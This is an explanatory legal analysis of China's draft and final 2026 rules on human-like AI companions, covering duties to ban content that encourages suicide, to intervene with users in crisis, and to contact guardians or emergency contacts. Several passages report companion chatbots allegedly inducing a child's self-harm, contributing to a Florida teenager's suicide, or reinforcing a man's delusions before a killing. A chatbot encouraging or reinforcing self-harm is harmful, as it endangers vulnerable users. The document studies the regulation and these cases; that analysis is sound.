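# Suicide and self-harm intervention duties in China's draft rules on human-like AI

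## What are China's rules on human-like AI, and why do they cover suicide?

China's rules on human-like AI govern services in which software imitates a person and maintains an emotional relationship with the user. The current regulation, known in English as the Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services (the Measures), took effect on 15 July 2026. It bans content that encourages suicide or self-harm and requires the provider (the company or individual that offers the service) to intervene when a user clearly states an intention to do either. The December 2025 version (the Draft) also required a human to take over the conversation at that point. The Measures do not include that requirement and have a narrower scope, so commentary on the Draft often does not apply to them.

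The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, wrote the Draft and coordinates supervision of these services across the country, while other ministries oversee their own fields. The CAC's provincial offices do much of the routine work, such as reviewing the safety evaluations that providers must file.

China has no general statute on AI, as 贾 and 龙 (2025) note in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary for the law firm Han Kun. The CAC therefore had to base the Draft on other laws, including the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. "Measures" of this kind are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies write to carry out existing statutes. They bind companies but rank below statutes and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Most Chinese AI regulation since 2022 has consisted of departmental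 rules or still lower-ranking documents, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026). "Interim" usually means that the regulator expects to revise a text as the field changes. It does not imply an expiry date, and the Draft had none.

A draft for comment has no legal force. The agency publishes it, collects opinions, revises the text, agrees it with any other ministries that will sign, and issues it as an order with a starting date. The CAC published this draft under its Chinese name (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) and took comments by email and post. Five bodies issued the final version as Order No. 21, according to the Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The CAC's co-signatories were the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State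 Administration for Market Regulation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | The CAC publishes the Draft |
| 25 January 2026 | The comment period ends |
| 10 April 2026 | The CAC and four other bodies issue the Measures |
| 15 July 2026 | The Measures take effect |

Real changes between draft and final text are normal. For example, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and removed the fines before publishing the final version in July, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) describes.

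### Companion chatbots and their users

Companion chatbots prompted the rules. Unlike ordinary chatbots, which answer questions and do tasks, companions play characters that users come back to, and their makers try to make the conversation and the apparent feelings as lifelike as they can. Siu, Osawa and Yang, reporting for The Information, describe a 15-year-old girl in Shanghai who relied for emotional support on a companion that appeared on her phone as a picture of a boy. Other users have created lovers modelled on television characters, or recreated dead relatives with customised voices, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Some companions have their own apps, such as MiniMax's Xingye. Others were features of general chatbots, including the Shanghai girl's companion, which she found on Doubao, China's most popular chatbot.

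The market was already large when the Draft appeared. AI social apps had 70.3 million active users in November 2025, making them the third-largest category of AI application in China, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited in the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *China Proposes Rules on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025). But Xingye and ByteDance's BagelBell had each lost more than 12% of their monthly users in the year to June 2025, according to a similar digest in Caixin Global's *China's AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025). There were also many small products. For *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我*, China Youth Daily reporters 邹 and 刘 (2026) searched an app store for "AI companionship" and found more than a hundred apps, some with a dozen or so downloads and some with hundreds of thousands.

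App counts probably understate how many people confide in AI, because users can do that with any chatbot. In 2025, researchers at the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed 8,563 school pupils in seven provinces and cities. Of the pupils who used AI, 46.4% said they took their troubles to it rather than to the people around them, and 21.5% said they wanted to talk only to AI. The Communist Party's newspaper, 人民日报, reported these figures in *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026). It also reported that China had 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025. More than a quarter of them were 19 or younger.

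### Which services the Draft covered

So it mattered a great deal whether the Draft covered general chatbots or only companion chatbots. According to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, Doubao alone had over 300 million monthly users by mid-2026. That is more than four times QuestMobile's figure for the whole companion category.

Article 2 of the Draft applied to products and services offered to the public in mainland China. They had to use AI to simulate human personality traits, patterns of thinking and styles of communication, and to interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio, video or other means. The article applied regardless of the provider's nationality or legal form, and 贾 and 龙 thought the wording could extend to services supplied from abroad.

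Which services the Draft covered depended largely on the term "emotional interaction", which it did not define. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, a newsletter analysis, called it more a descriptive concept than a legal term. A virtual boyfriend was clearly covered, but it was unclear whether the Draft also covered a friendly language tutor or a general assistant whose user starts talking about a divorce.

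Commentators differ on which products the Draft covers. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) listed personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots alongside companions. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gave only companionship and role-play products as examples.

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Singer and Sheehan (2026) found arguments for and against reading the Draft as covering chatbots in general. The wording favoured this broad reading, because almost any public chatbot simulates human ways of communicating, and most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. The Draft also imposed extra duties on "emotional companionship services", which would make little sense if it covered only those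 services. But providers would have needed each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations, and Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would impose this on every chatbot company while China was competing hard in AI. Their guess about the regulator's priorities proved sound, as the final text covers only continuing emotional interaction and exempts services that do not involve it, such as customer support and work assistants.

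Before that, there was a proposal to draw the line by behaviour instead of by product. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, suggested three criteria, which Singer and Sheehan report as follows:

1. The AI has a capability for recognising emotions, and that capability is currently active.
2. The results of the recognition affect what the model produces.
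3. The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue that met any two of the criteria would count as emotional interaction. The rules could therefore exclude a chatbot while it fixed a spreadsheet but cover the same chatbot later, once a dialogue met two criteria.

The test gives emotion recognition more weight than its other criteria. The second criterion depends on the first, since recognition cannot affect a reply unless it is running, so every dialogue that passes must involve emotion recognition and at least one other sign. A character scripted to speak tenderly without trying to read the user's mood would meet only the third criterion and fail the test. A general assistant built to notice distress and answer gently would meet all three. If that is right, a company could bring an ordinary chatbot under the rules by adding the kind of suicide screening the rules were meant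 to promote, which seems a strange incentive. Hong's proposal discusses pitfalls, according to Singer and Sheehan, so it may address this one. The test would also be hard to apply, because a large language model can pick up on a user's mood without a separate component, and it is not obvious how an inspector would establish that recognition was "active".

### Why the CAC acted

The Chinese state has promoted emotional AI for years, so hostility to the products does not explain the rules. 董 and 汪 (2026), two scholars at Xiamen University, recount that the state's 2017 AI plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction and that a 2025 State Council document called for faster development of companion applications. The Draft itself encouraged companionship services for the elderly. The CAC wanted the industry to cause fewer casualties, and it had several reasons to expect them.

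The oldest of these is addiction. China already restricts the hours that minors may play video games, bars them from using phones at school and requires mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The 2023 rules on generative AI included a vague call to prevent addiction, but they gave no detail and no enforcement followed. Singer and Sheehan see the Draft as the first time this whole set of measures has been applied to AI. The Draft's own minor mode and its pop-up telling users to take a break after two hours resemble the earlier rules. Nothing in the gaming rules, as Singer and Sheehan describe them, explains why the CAC also addressed suicide.

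Emotional dependence entered official AI policy in September 2025, when China released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. The National Computer Network Emergency Response Center led the drafting under the CAC's guidance (MLex, *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls*, 2025). The new version warned that human-like products "can lead users to form emotional dependence", and that this dependence then shapes their behaviour (translated in Jiang, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, 2025). Singer and Sheehan interpret the Draft, which came three months later, as a response to the framework.

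China had also had problems with its own companion apps. On 19 June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a popular companion app also known as Dreamland AI, for a formal reprimand and told it to fix its content moderation at once, according to MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025). The complaint concerned vulgar and sexually suggestive content that harmed minors; the reports do not mention suicide. The summons did not resolve the problem. In May 2026 the app appeared again, alongside one called EchoMe, in the OECD's *AI Virtual Companion Apps Expose Minors to Sexual and Violent Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The episode helps explain why the CAC wanted binding rules for companion apps and special protection for minors, but it does little to explain the duty to intervene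 when a user talks about suicide.

The best evidence points to a US case as the source of this concern. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long conversations with a character on the platform Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Chinese readers could follow the case within weeks of the lawsuit. For example, Greenfield (2024) set out the mother's claims in *人工智能聊天机器人导致一名14岁男孩自杀,这些危险信号需要及时关注*, published in the Chinese edition of Fortune. Singer and Sheehan found that the case is frequently cited in Chinese policy circles, and they credit that attention with putting dependence into the September framework.

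An official commentary released with the Draft, written by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, fits this account. According to Geopolitechs's summary, Li listed "protect life and safety" among the aims of the new rules and illustrated the dangers with the lawsuits against Character.AI and Italy's penalties against Replika, another companion app. Both examples are foreign, although Li was making the public case for the rules and would have had good reason to cite a well-known Chinese death if there had been one.

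### Has a chatbot been linked to a death in China?

There appears to be no publicly documented case in China. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that China had not yet had incidents as highly publicised as the American ones. Neither Sixth Tone's report on the Measures in July nor the long People's Daily article on children and AI companions in August mentions a death. The People's Daily article describes a 15-year-old girl in psychotherapy at a Beijing hospital whose "vital friend" turned out to be an AI, but it does not suggest she had harmed herself.

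Two vaguer claims suggest otherwise. 贾 and 龙 wrote that "extreme" incidents reported in the media had sped up regulation, without saying what the incidents were or where they happened. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers described a teenager in China who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under the influence of its suggestive conversation. They gave no name, date, place or source, and did not say that she died. The case may well be real, but readers can't verify it from their account.

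In October 2026, Chinese media covered the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer from Jiangsu province. 凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026) reported that her parents were suing OpenAI over medical advice they say ChatGPT gave her. Her case is not an example of a chatbot-linked suicide in China, because she lived in Seattle and the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy.

The lack of a known case in China is weak evidence that there have been none. Much of what the public knows about the American deaths comes from complaints that families filed in court. China relies mainly on administrative oversight in this area and much less on lawsuits, so a similar death there would have fewer ways to become public.

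## What did the December 2025 draft require when a user talks about suicide?

The Draft dealt with suicide mainly in Article 7, which restricted what the AI could produce, and Article 11, which set out what the provider had to do when a user seemed to be in danger. Article 11 required a stronger response as the signs of danger became clearer. A human had to take over the conversation only when a user explicitly stated an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm. Many press summaries got this condition wrong, and some of the Draft's other articles do not fit easily with it.

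### The bans in Article 7

Article 7 of the Draft listed seven kinds of prohibited activity and a catch-all. Item 5 prohibited harming a user's physical health by encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm, and damaging a user's dignity or mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation. The article applied to using human-like AI services as well as providing them, so a user who built a character to glorify self-harm could also violate it.

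A provider breaches item 2 by generating or spreading the content. Item 5 prohibits harming the user by certain means, so a provider could argue that it has broken the rule only if somebody was hurt. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that argument, since the rule was meant to prevent injuries.

The word "hinting" in item 5 is hard to apply. 贾 and 龙 point out that in conversations with images, a provider would have to judge whether a colour or other element has a special meaning. Role play raises the same problem, because a character could describe death as a quiet place where it and the user could be together without explicitly encouraging suicide.

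Chinese media have reported at least one example of the conduct that item 5 targets. 董 and 汪 cite reports from June 2025 that AI chat apps, including Zhumengdao, had serious safety problems and that such software had induced a ten-year-old girl to injure herself. This allegation is more serious than the vulgar content that led to Zhumengdao's reprimand that month.

The Chinese text of the draft banned only content that promotes gambling, which is narrower than the ban on "gambling-related" content that Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’* described. An AI companion could still talk with a user about gambling debts, which matters here because the user may be in despair about them.

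If a user tells an AI companion that they want to die and it changes the subject to films, the provider has complied with Article 7's ban because the companion has encouraged nothing. But the provider has probably breached Article 11's duty to act, because the companion has offered no comfort and no route to help. A company can comply with the ban by checking the model's replies and blocking any it is unsure about. To comply with the duty, it has to read what users write, work out who is in danger and have a response ready. A filter that blocked every reply containing the word "suicide" would help with the ban but could cause a breach of the duty, because it would also block the message telling the user where to find help.

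### The three steps of Article 11

| Step | What the provider discovers | What the provider had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extreme emotion or addiction | Take "necessary measures" to intervene |
| 2 | A high-risk tendency that threatens the user's life, health or property | Promptly send a reply template that comforts the user and encourages them to seek help, and offer professional support |
| 3 | Explicit intent to carry out suicide, self-harm or another extreme act | Have a human take over the conversation, and promptly try to reach the guardian or emergency contact |

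The article did not number these steps, but commentators read it similarly. Mayer Brown calls the framework tiered, and *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and US rules, describes a response that escalates step by step and brings in the user's real-life relationships at the highest level of risk. Users did not have to pass through the steps in order, so someone whose first message was an explicit statement of intent would go straight to the third.

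Providers had to be able to recognise a user's state and to assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence on the service, while protecting privacy. This applied to every user, including those who never mentioned suicide. Read literally, the Chinese text required intervention when a user showed both extreme emotions and addiction, but Geopolitechs translates the "and" as "or", and 辛 reads it the same way. They are surely right, since requiring both would excuse a provider from helping a desperate person who was using the app for the first time.

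All three steps began when the provider "discovered" (发现) the relevant sign. The Draft did not add "or should have discovered", so a provider whose system missed a clear statement could argue that its duty to take over never arose. The standing duty to be able to recognise a user's state weakens that argument, because a system that regularly misses explicit statements would hardly meet it. But the Draft set no accuracy standard, and it is unclear how a regulator would treat a single missed message. Zhao Wenya, a lawyer at Beijing Ocean Law Firm, told Sixth Tone that identifying suicidal intent was one of the significant challenges in implementing the rules.

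The second step required the provider to prepare reply templates in advance. This step went beyond suicide prevention because it also mentioned property, so a user about to send their savings to a fraudster was also supposed to receive a template reply. It did not require any employee to look at the conversation.

William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* interprets the third step as a capability the service must have, rather than a promise of best efforts. The wording supports this for the takeover, since it contains no "where possible". Article 9 also supports it, because it required providers to design and deploy safety measures together with the functions they protect. The duty to contact someone was less strict, because the provider had to "take measures" to reach the guardian or emergency contact, and an unanswered call might satisfy that.

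### Would any mention of suicide have triggered a takeover?

The draft did not require a chatbot to transfer the conversation to a human every time a user mentioned suicide, although several outlets reported that it did. IBTimes UK's *China Cracks Down on AI* said a transfer would be required whenever a user "references suicide". The AI-generated summary attached to NDTV's *China proposes landmark rules to end AI-assisted suicide, self-harm and violence* contains the same error.

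The condition in the Chinese text was much narrower than the press's reading of it. The user had to state clearly (明确提出) that they would carry out (实施) suicide or self-harm. A student who wants help with an essay on suicide prevention and a man whose brother died by suicide might both mention the subject, but neither has said that they will harm themselves. On the press's reading, a provider would have had to bring a stranger into the bereaved man's conversation and telephone his family. A user who writes that they wish they could go to sleep and not wake up has probably shown a high-risk tendency, which called for a reply template and an offer of professional help.

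Other summaries made different errors. Sixth Tone limited the takeover to minors and older users, but it applied to users of any age; the draft's sentence about those two groups concerned registration. Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations on Human-Like AI* listed comfort, professional help and takeover as examples of measures a provider might choose, which wrongly implied that the takeover was optional. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) was more accurate. It tied the takeover to expressed suicidal or self-harmful intent but omitted the requirement that the statement be explicit.

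Some cases are hard to classify even under the correct reading. "After tonight I won't bother you any more" is alarming but not explicit. A user who says they hurt themselves yesterday has clearly raised self-harm, but not as something they are about to do. People who self-harm often don't intend to die, yet the Draft put suicide and self-harm at the same step.

The third step also covered "extreme situations such as" suicide and self-harm. The Chinese word translated as "such as" (等) can mean that there are other examples or mark the end of a complete list. The first reading seems more natural here because a general category follows the word, though the Draft gave no other examples. The verb "carry out" suggests that the user must be planning to do something. A woman who says that her husband beats her would therefore probably fall outside the third step, although she is in danger and the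 second step would cover her.

A threat to kill somebody else is the best candidate for another extreme situation. The second step covered only dangers to the user's own life, health or property, so without the open reading, Article 11 would have contained no specific response to a user calmly planning a murder. Such a case is plausible. 董 and 汪 discuss a US lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself. But the third step fits such cases badly, because the emergency contact could be the person under threat.

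### Whom could the provider contact?

The duty to contact someone covered all users, but Article 11 of the Draft required providers to collect details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration only from minors and older people. Other adults could sign up without naming anyone. If a 35-year-old explicitly stated an intent to die by suicide, a human would have to take over, but the provider might have nobody to call. Article 11 offered no fallback, such as a duty to alert the police or an ambulance service.

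董 and 汪 criticise the final Measures for identifying vulnerable users by age alone, and the criticism also applies to the Draft. They propose that providers also collect contact details at registration from people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems. This would fill part of the gap, but only if people disclosed a diagnosis to a chatbot company when they registered. They accept that such information is sensitive and that mishandling it could violate users' privacy.

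Article 13 added a duty for older users. If a danger to their life, health or property arose while they were using the service, the provider had to promptly notify their emergency contact and offer channels for psychological support or emergency rescue, even if the user had made no explicit statement. The provider might therefore have to contact a 70-year-old's family in a situation where a younger adult would receive only a reply template. The Draft did not define "older", though China's law on the rights of older people uses 60. It was also inconsistent about how providers should get the contact's details. Under Article 11, they had to *require* the details at registration, while under Article 13 they had to *guide* older users to set up a contact.

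Article 12 also let guardians receive real-time safety alerts and usage summaries when a child used an emotional companionship service. It did not specify how serious a risk had to be to trigger an alert.

The Draft did not make clear what the provider could tell the person it contacted. Article 14 prohibited giving a user's interaction data to third parties without explicit consent, unless the law provided otherwise. The Draft did not distinguish between telling a mother that her son may be in danger and sending her his conversation with a virtual girlfriend.

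### Article 23 and suspending the user

Article 23 is the hardest part of the Draft to reconcile with helping someone in crisis. If a provider discovered that a user "has a major safety hazard" (存在重大安全隐患), it had to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending or ending the service to that user, keep records, and report to the relevant authorities. 贾 and 龙 observe that the reporting duty depends largely on how one interprets "major safety hazard", which the Draft did not define.

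The article can be read as covering security risks rather than users in distress, and the drafters probably meant it that way. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", and Geopolitechs translates the phrase as "major security risks involving users". Article 22 used almost the same expression for faults that the provider or the authorities had found in the service. Suspension, record-keeping and a report to the authorities are also measures one would expect against a fraudster or someone using a companion to produce banned content.

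Read literally, though, the article covered more than that. It is hard to argue that a person who has just announced a suicide attempt presents no major safety hazard, and the article made no exception for people already covered by Article 11. If both articles applied, the provider had to bring a human into the conversation and also restrict or end the user's access to the service.

A careful provider could comply with both. Restricting functions was one of the permitted measures, so the provider could switch off the AI character and keep the channel to the human open. But the Draft did not forbid closing the account instead, which costs far less than keeping trained people on call. A user in crisis would then lose the companion they had confided in. A duty to report suicidal users to an unnamed authority could also lead people to hide suicidal thoughts, which would defeat the purpose of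 Article 11. One sentence excluding users in distress from Article 23 would have solved most of these problems.

### An invented conversation

The Draft did not require providers to intervene when a user expressed ordinary sadness. If a woman who talked to a companion character most evenings wrote that work had gone badly and she felt low, the provider had only its standing duty to assess her mood and her dependence on the app, while Article 7 prohibited the character from harming her through abuse or manipulation.

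Over the next two hours, Lin becomes frantic. She writes that she can't stop crying and that the character is the only one she can bear to talk to. This looks like extreme emotion and possibly addiction, so the provider has to take "necessary measures". It might have the character suggest calling a friend, or pause the role play. Lin also gets two pop-ups. Article 16 required a reminder that the content comes from AI when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, and Article 17 required a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Someone in her state probably shouldn't be prompted to put the app away, but the Draft made no exception for this.

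Lin then says that she has lost her savings through online gambling and that her family would be better off without her. Her life and property are now both at risk, so the second step applies, and the provider must promptly send its reply template and offer professional help. The character can discuss her losses, but if it urged her to win the money back with another bet, the provider would arguably breach the gambling ban. If it agreed that her family would be better off without her, the provider might breach item 5.

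Lin asks whether the character would miss her. Most people reading her messages would be very worried by now, but she has not stated an intention, so the second step still applies. A few minutes later she writes that she is going to kill herself tonight. Now a human has to take over, and the provider has to try to reach her guardian or emergency contact. Lin is an adult with no guardian, and the Draft did not require the app to ask her for an emergency contact when she registered, so the provider has nobody to call unless she volunteered one.

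If Lin were 72, the provider would have had to notify her emergency contact when she described her losses and despair, before she stated any intention. If she were 16, the provider would have had contact details for a guardian or emergency contact on file, and a parent might already have received a safety alert.

If Lin did not want to talk to the human, she could end the takeover by typing a keyword to exit. Article 18 required emotional companionship services to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, and it made no exception for emergencies.

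### What the Draft left undefined

The Draft described the takeover in a single clause, and a provider trying to build one would have had to guess at most of the details:

- How quickly did a human have to join? The word "promptly" applied to the reply template and to contacting the family, but not to the takeover itself. 辛 describes the takeover as immediate, which is sensible but adds something to the text.
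- What qualifications did the human need? Article 8 required content management staff suited to the product's size, business and users. It did not require training in counselling or crisis work, so an ordinary content moderator might have been enough.
- What counted as taking over? A person who approves replies that the AI has drafted is involved in the conversation, but arguably has not taken it over.
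- Did anyone have to tell the user? Article 16 required a clear notice that the user was talking to AI, and that notice would be false from the moment a human stepped in. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, whose objection Singer and Sheehan report, warned that a stranger's sudden appearance in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse.
- When could the AI resume? The Draft did not make this depend on the human's judgement, the user's condition or any waiting period. A provider could have handed Lin back to her companion after ten minutes.

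The regulator would have had some opportunity to see how companies answered these questions through the security assessments that providers had to file. Article 22 required each assessment to cover how the provider identified high-risk tendencies, its emergency measures and its human takeovers. Mayer Brown and William Fry both describe the last item as a review of takeover *mechanisms*. The Chinese wording (人工接管情况) is broader and could include what happened in actual takeovers. But the Draft did not require specific figures, such as the number of takeovers or the time users waited. The first assessment was due at launch, when a provider would have had little to report except plans.

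Some of the vagueness was probably deliberate. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese AI regulations often state general requirements and leave definitions and testing methods to technical standards. For the 2023 rules on generative AI, the detailed tests came several months after the regulation. By February 2026, TC260 had called for submissions for a standard to accompany the Draft. The standard's contents were not public, and Singer and Sheehan expected it mainly to define "emotional interaction". Providers could not be sure it would also cover how to run a takeover.

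## What changed in the rules that took effect in July 2026?

The Measures no longer require a human to take over when a user states an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm. Instead, the provider must take "necessary measures" and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must now ask all users for a contact, and a major financial loss also triggers the duty to call that person. But the Measures cover fewer services than the Draft did.

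Complete translations of the Measures include the Japanese one by シティユーワ法律事務所 and an English one in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026). The main changes that bear on suicide are:

| Subject | Draft (December 2025) | Measures (in force since July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Art. 2: human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Art. 2: only *continuing* emotional interaction; work, study and customer-service tools without it are exempt |
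| Ban on encouraging suicide | Art. 7: applies to providing and using a service | Art. 8: applies to providing a service |
| Recognising risk | Art. 11: be able to recognise users' states; assess emotions and dependence | Art. 13: promptly identify the safety risks users face |
| Extreme emotion | Art. 11: "necessary measures" | Art. 13: calming content and encouragement to seek help |
| High-risk tendency | Art. 11: reply template and professional support | No separate step |
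| Clear intent to attempt suicide or self-harm | Art. 11: human takeover, and measures to reach the guardian or emergency contact | Art. 13: "necessary measures" such as assistance, and prompt contact with the guardian or emergency contact |
| Major property loss | Art. 11: reply template and professional support if property is at risk | Art. 13: same response as for clear suicidal intent |
| Contact details at registration | Art. 11: minors and older people | Art. 12: users in general |
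| Companionship for minors | Art. 12: allowed with a guardian's consent | Art. 14: no virtual partners or relatives |
| Security assessment | Art. 22: includes human takeover | Art. 23: includes "intervention management" |
| Major safety risk | Art. 23: restrict or suspend a risky *user* and report to the authorities | Art. 24: restrict or stop a risky *service* and keep records |

### How Article 13 works

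Article 13 of the Measures replaces Article 11 of the Draft and reduces its three steps to two. If a provider discovers that a user shows extreme emotion, it must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, or faces or has already suffered a major loss of property, the provider must take necessary measures to intervene, such as providing assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

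The Measures drop the Draft's middle step, for users who seemed at high risk but had stated no intention, and do not mention professional support for users in distress. Someone who writes that they wish they could go to sleep and not wake up will probably get a calming message, which might not tell them where to find a counsellor. Neither Geopolitechs nor *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, lists this change. It may well affect more people than the loss of the takeover, since many people in distress never state a plan.

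The translations differ on how clear the danger has to be. In Geopolitechs' version, the user must clearly *express* an intention. In the Japanese version, an extreme state that threatens life or health, such as carrying out suicide or self-harm, must be clearly *shown*. The Japanese wording could cover a man who says goodbye to everyone he knows without saying what he will do. It could also cover a woman who describes beatings by her husband, although the Draft's strongest step probably did not cover her. If it does, the provider would have to contact her emergency contact, who might be her husband.

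The duty to notice danger has become stricter. The Draft required providers to be able to recognise a user's state, while the Measures require them to promptly identify the risks users face. A provider that misses a clear statement of intent may therefore breach this duty even if it never "discovered" the intent. Article 13 makes this duty subject to protecting privacy and personal information and sets no accuracy standard.

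The new treatment of property would greatly change the case of Lin, the invented user who lost her savings through online gambling. The Draft did not require anyone to call her family when she described the losses, but the Measures require the provider to intervene and contact her emergency contact once it discovers a "major" loss, a term they do not define. Her family might learn about the gambling from a chatbot company before she has said she intends to die. When she later writes that she is going to kill herself tonight, the provider has to act again, but no human has to join the conversation.

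It is unclear why the drafters put financial loss alongside suicide. They may have been thinking of fraud, which the Draft also required providers to guard against, or of financial ruin as a warning sign. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives major property loss as an example of a life-threatening situation, which fits the second explanation. The Han Kun lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the provider contacts the family "where necessary". That limit would be sensible, but neither translation of Article 13 contains it.

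### Can a provider still use human takeover?

A provider may still bring in a human. The Measures name assistance only as an example of a necessary measure, and they do not prohibit staff from joining a conversation. It is less clear whether a regulator could require a provider to do this.

The drafting history suggests that the final rules do not require a human to take over the conversation. The CAC removed the takeover from the intervention duty, and replaced it with "intervention management" in the list of things a security assessment must cover. This looks deliberate, and a provider could fairly object if an inspector interpreted the new wording as still requiring a takeover.

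The provider's choice still has limits. Article 13 already requires a calming message for extreme emotion, so a user who clearly intends to die should presumably get more. The assistance must also be "corresponding", meaning suited to the situation. If a user repeats an intention to die after several automated replies and the emergency contact does not answer, human takeover may be the only useful measure left. A regulator could then argue that it was necessary, even though the Measures do not require it in every case.

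In most cases, the final rules probably permit a fully automated response. The software could pause the character, display a crisis line and message the emergency contact. The same response to an explicit statement of intent would have clearly breached the Draft.

The Measures give the provider much less choice about contacting a user's guardian or emergency contact. The Draft required it to take steps to reach them, whereas the Measures require it to contact them promptly. Article 13 makes no exception for a user who objects or for a contact who would make things worse. The provider also no longer needs to have a human moderator in the conversation, who might have noticed such a problem.

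In an interview published after the Measures took effect, Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, said regulators will have to keep working out the limits of intervention in practice, balancing users' autonomy against necessary protection (Legal Affairs Reference, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). They can do this partly through the security assessment, which requires a provider that relies on software alone to describe its arrangements to the provincial regulator.

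The legal scholars 董 and 汪 propose amending Article 13 to involve people earlier, rather than to restore the takeover. A provider would assess a user's risk before opening features such as a customised romantic partner or highly immersive role play, and could then limit functions, have a person intervene or provide special protection. It would repeat the assessment if the user's behaviour changed markedly, and users could ask a human to review the result. This might identify some people at risk before a crisis, but a user who was well when they signed up could still reach a crisis without any contact with staff.

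### Who has to name a contact?

The Draft often left a provider with nobody to call when an adult was in danger. Article 12 appears to fill this gap, which was one of the Draft's largest. Providers must now require users to register and supply necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, and the article does not limit this to minors and older people.

It is not entirely clear whether Article 12 requires every adult to name a contact. The article gives examples of "necessary" information, so a provider could argue that it needs only the age of a 35-year-old user. 董 and 汪 may also read it narrowly, since they propose collecting contacts from particular vulnerable groups, which would add little if everyone already had to name one. The broad reading seems to fit Article 13 better, because that article requires prompt contact for users of any age, and providers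 often couldn't do this without a name and number.

The Measures do not address users who leave the field blank or enter a false number. They also keep the Draft's limits on sharing interaction data, so the provider still has to work out how much it can tell the person it calls. It could ask for consent in the service agreement that Article 12 requires it to sign with each user.

### Other changes that affect users at risk

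Article 8 of the Measures more clearly bans content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. It prohibits generating such content, whereas the Draft prohibited harming the user with it. Geopolitechs' translation still says that the content "thereby harms" the user's health, but the Chinese summary by 段 and colleagues treats harmfulness as a quality of the content, with encouragement of suicide as an example. On that reading, a regulator would not need to show that a user was harmed. The article also no longer applies to using a service, so a user who builds a character to glorify self-harm does not breach it, though the provider may.

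Article 14 is meant to prevent minors from forming an attachment to the AI in the first place. The Draft allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent. The Measures prohibit virtual relatives, partners and other virtual intimate relationships for everyone under 18, even if a parent agrees. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. It is unclear whether a virtual friend counts as an intimate relationship, so the 15-year-old in Beijing whose "vital friend" was an AI might have been able to keep it. Minors can also avoid the ban by registering with an adult's phone number or identity number, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026).

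The Measures removed some of the Draft's special protections for older users. The Draft required providers to call an older user's emergency contact if the user's life, health or property was in danger. Article 15 of the Measures instead requires guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings and a prompt response when older users ask for help. If an older user states an intention to die, Article 13 applies as it does to everyone else. The CAC also dropped the ban on simulating an older user's relatives.

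Article 24 removes the Draft's conflict between rescuing users and suspending them. It applies when the *service*, rather than the user, has a major safety risk, and it does not require providers to report to the authorities. A provider that discovers its companion encourages self-harm may have to switch the companion off, but the article gives it no grounds to close the account of a user who asks for help.

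### Which services are left?

段 and colleagues regard continuity as the key to the Measures' definition of a human-like service, which covers long-term emotional companionship but not a single exchange with a customer-service bot.

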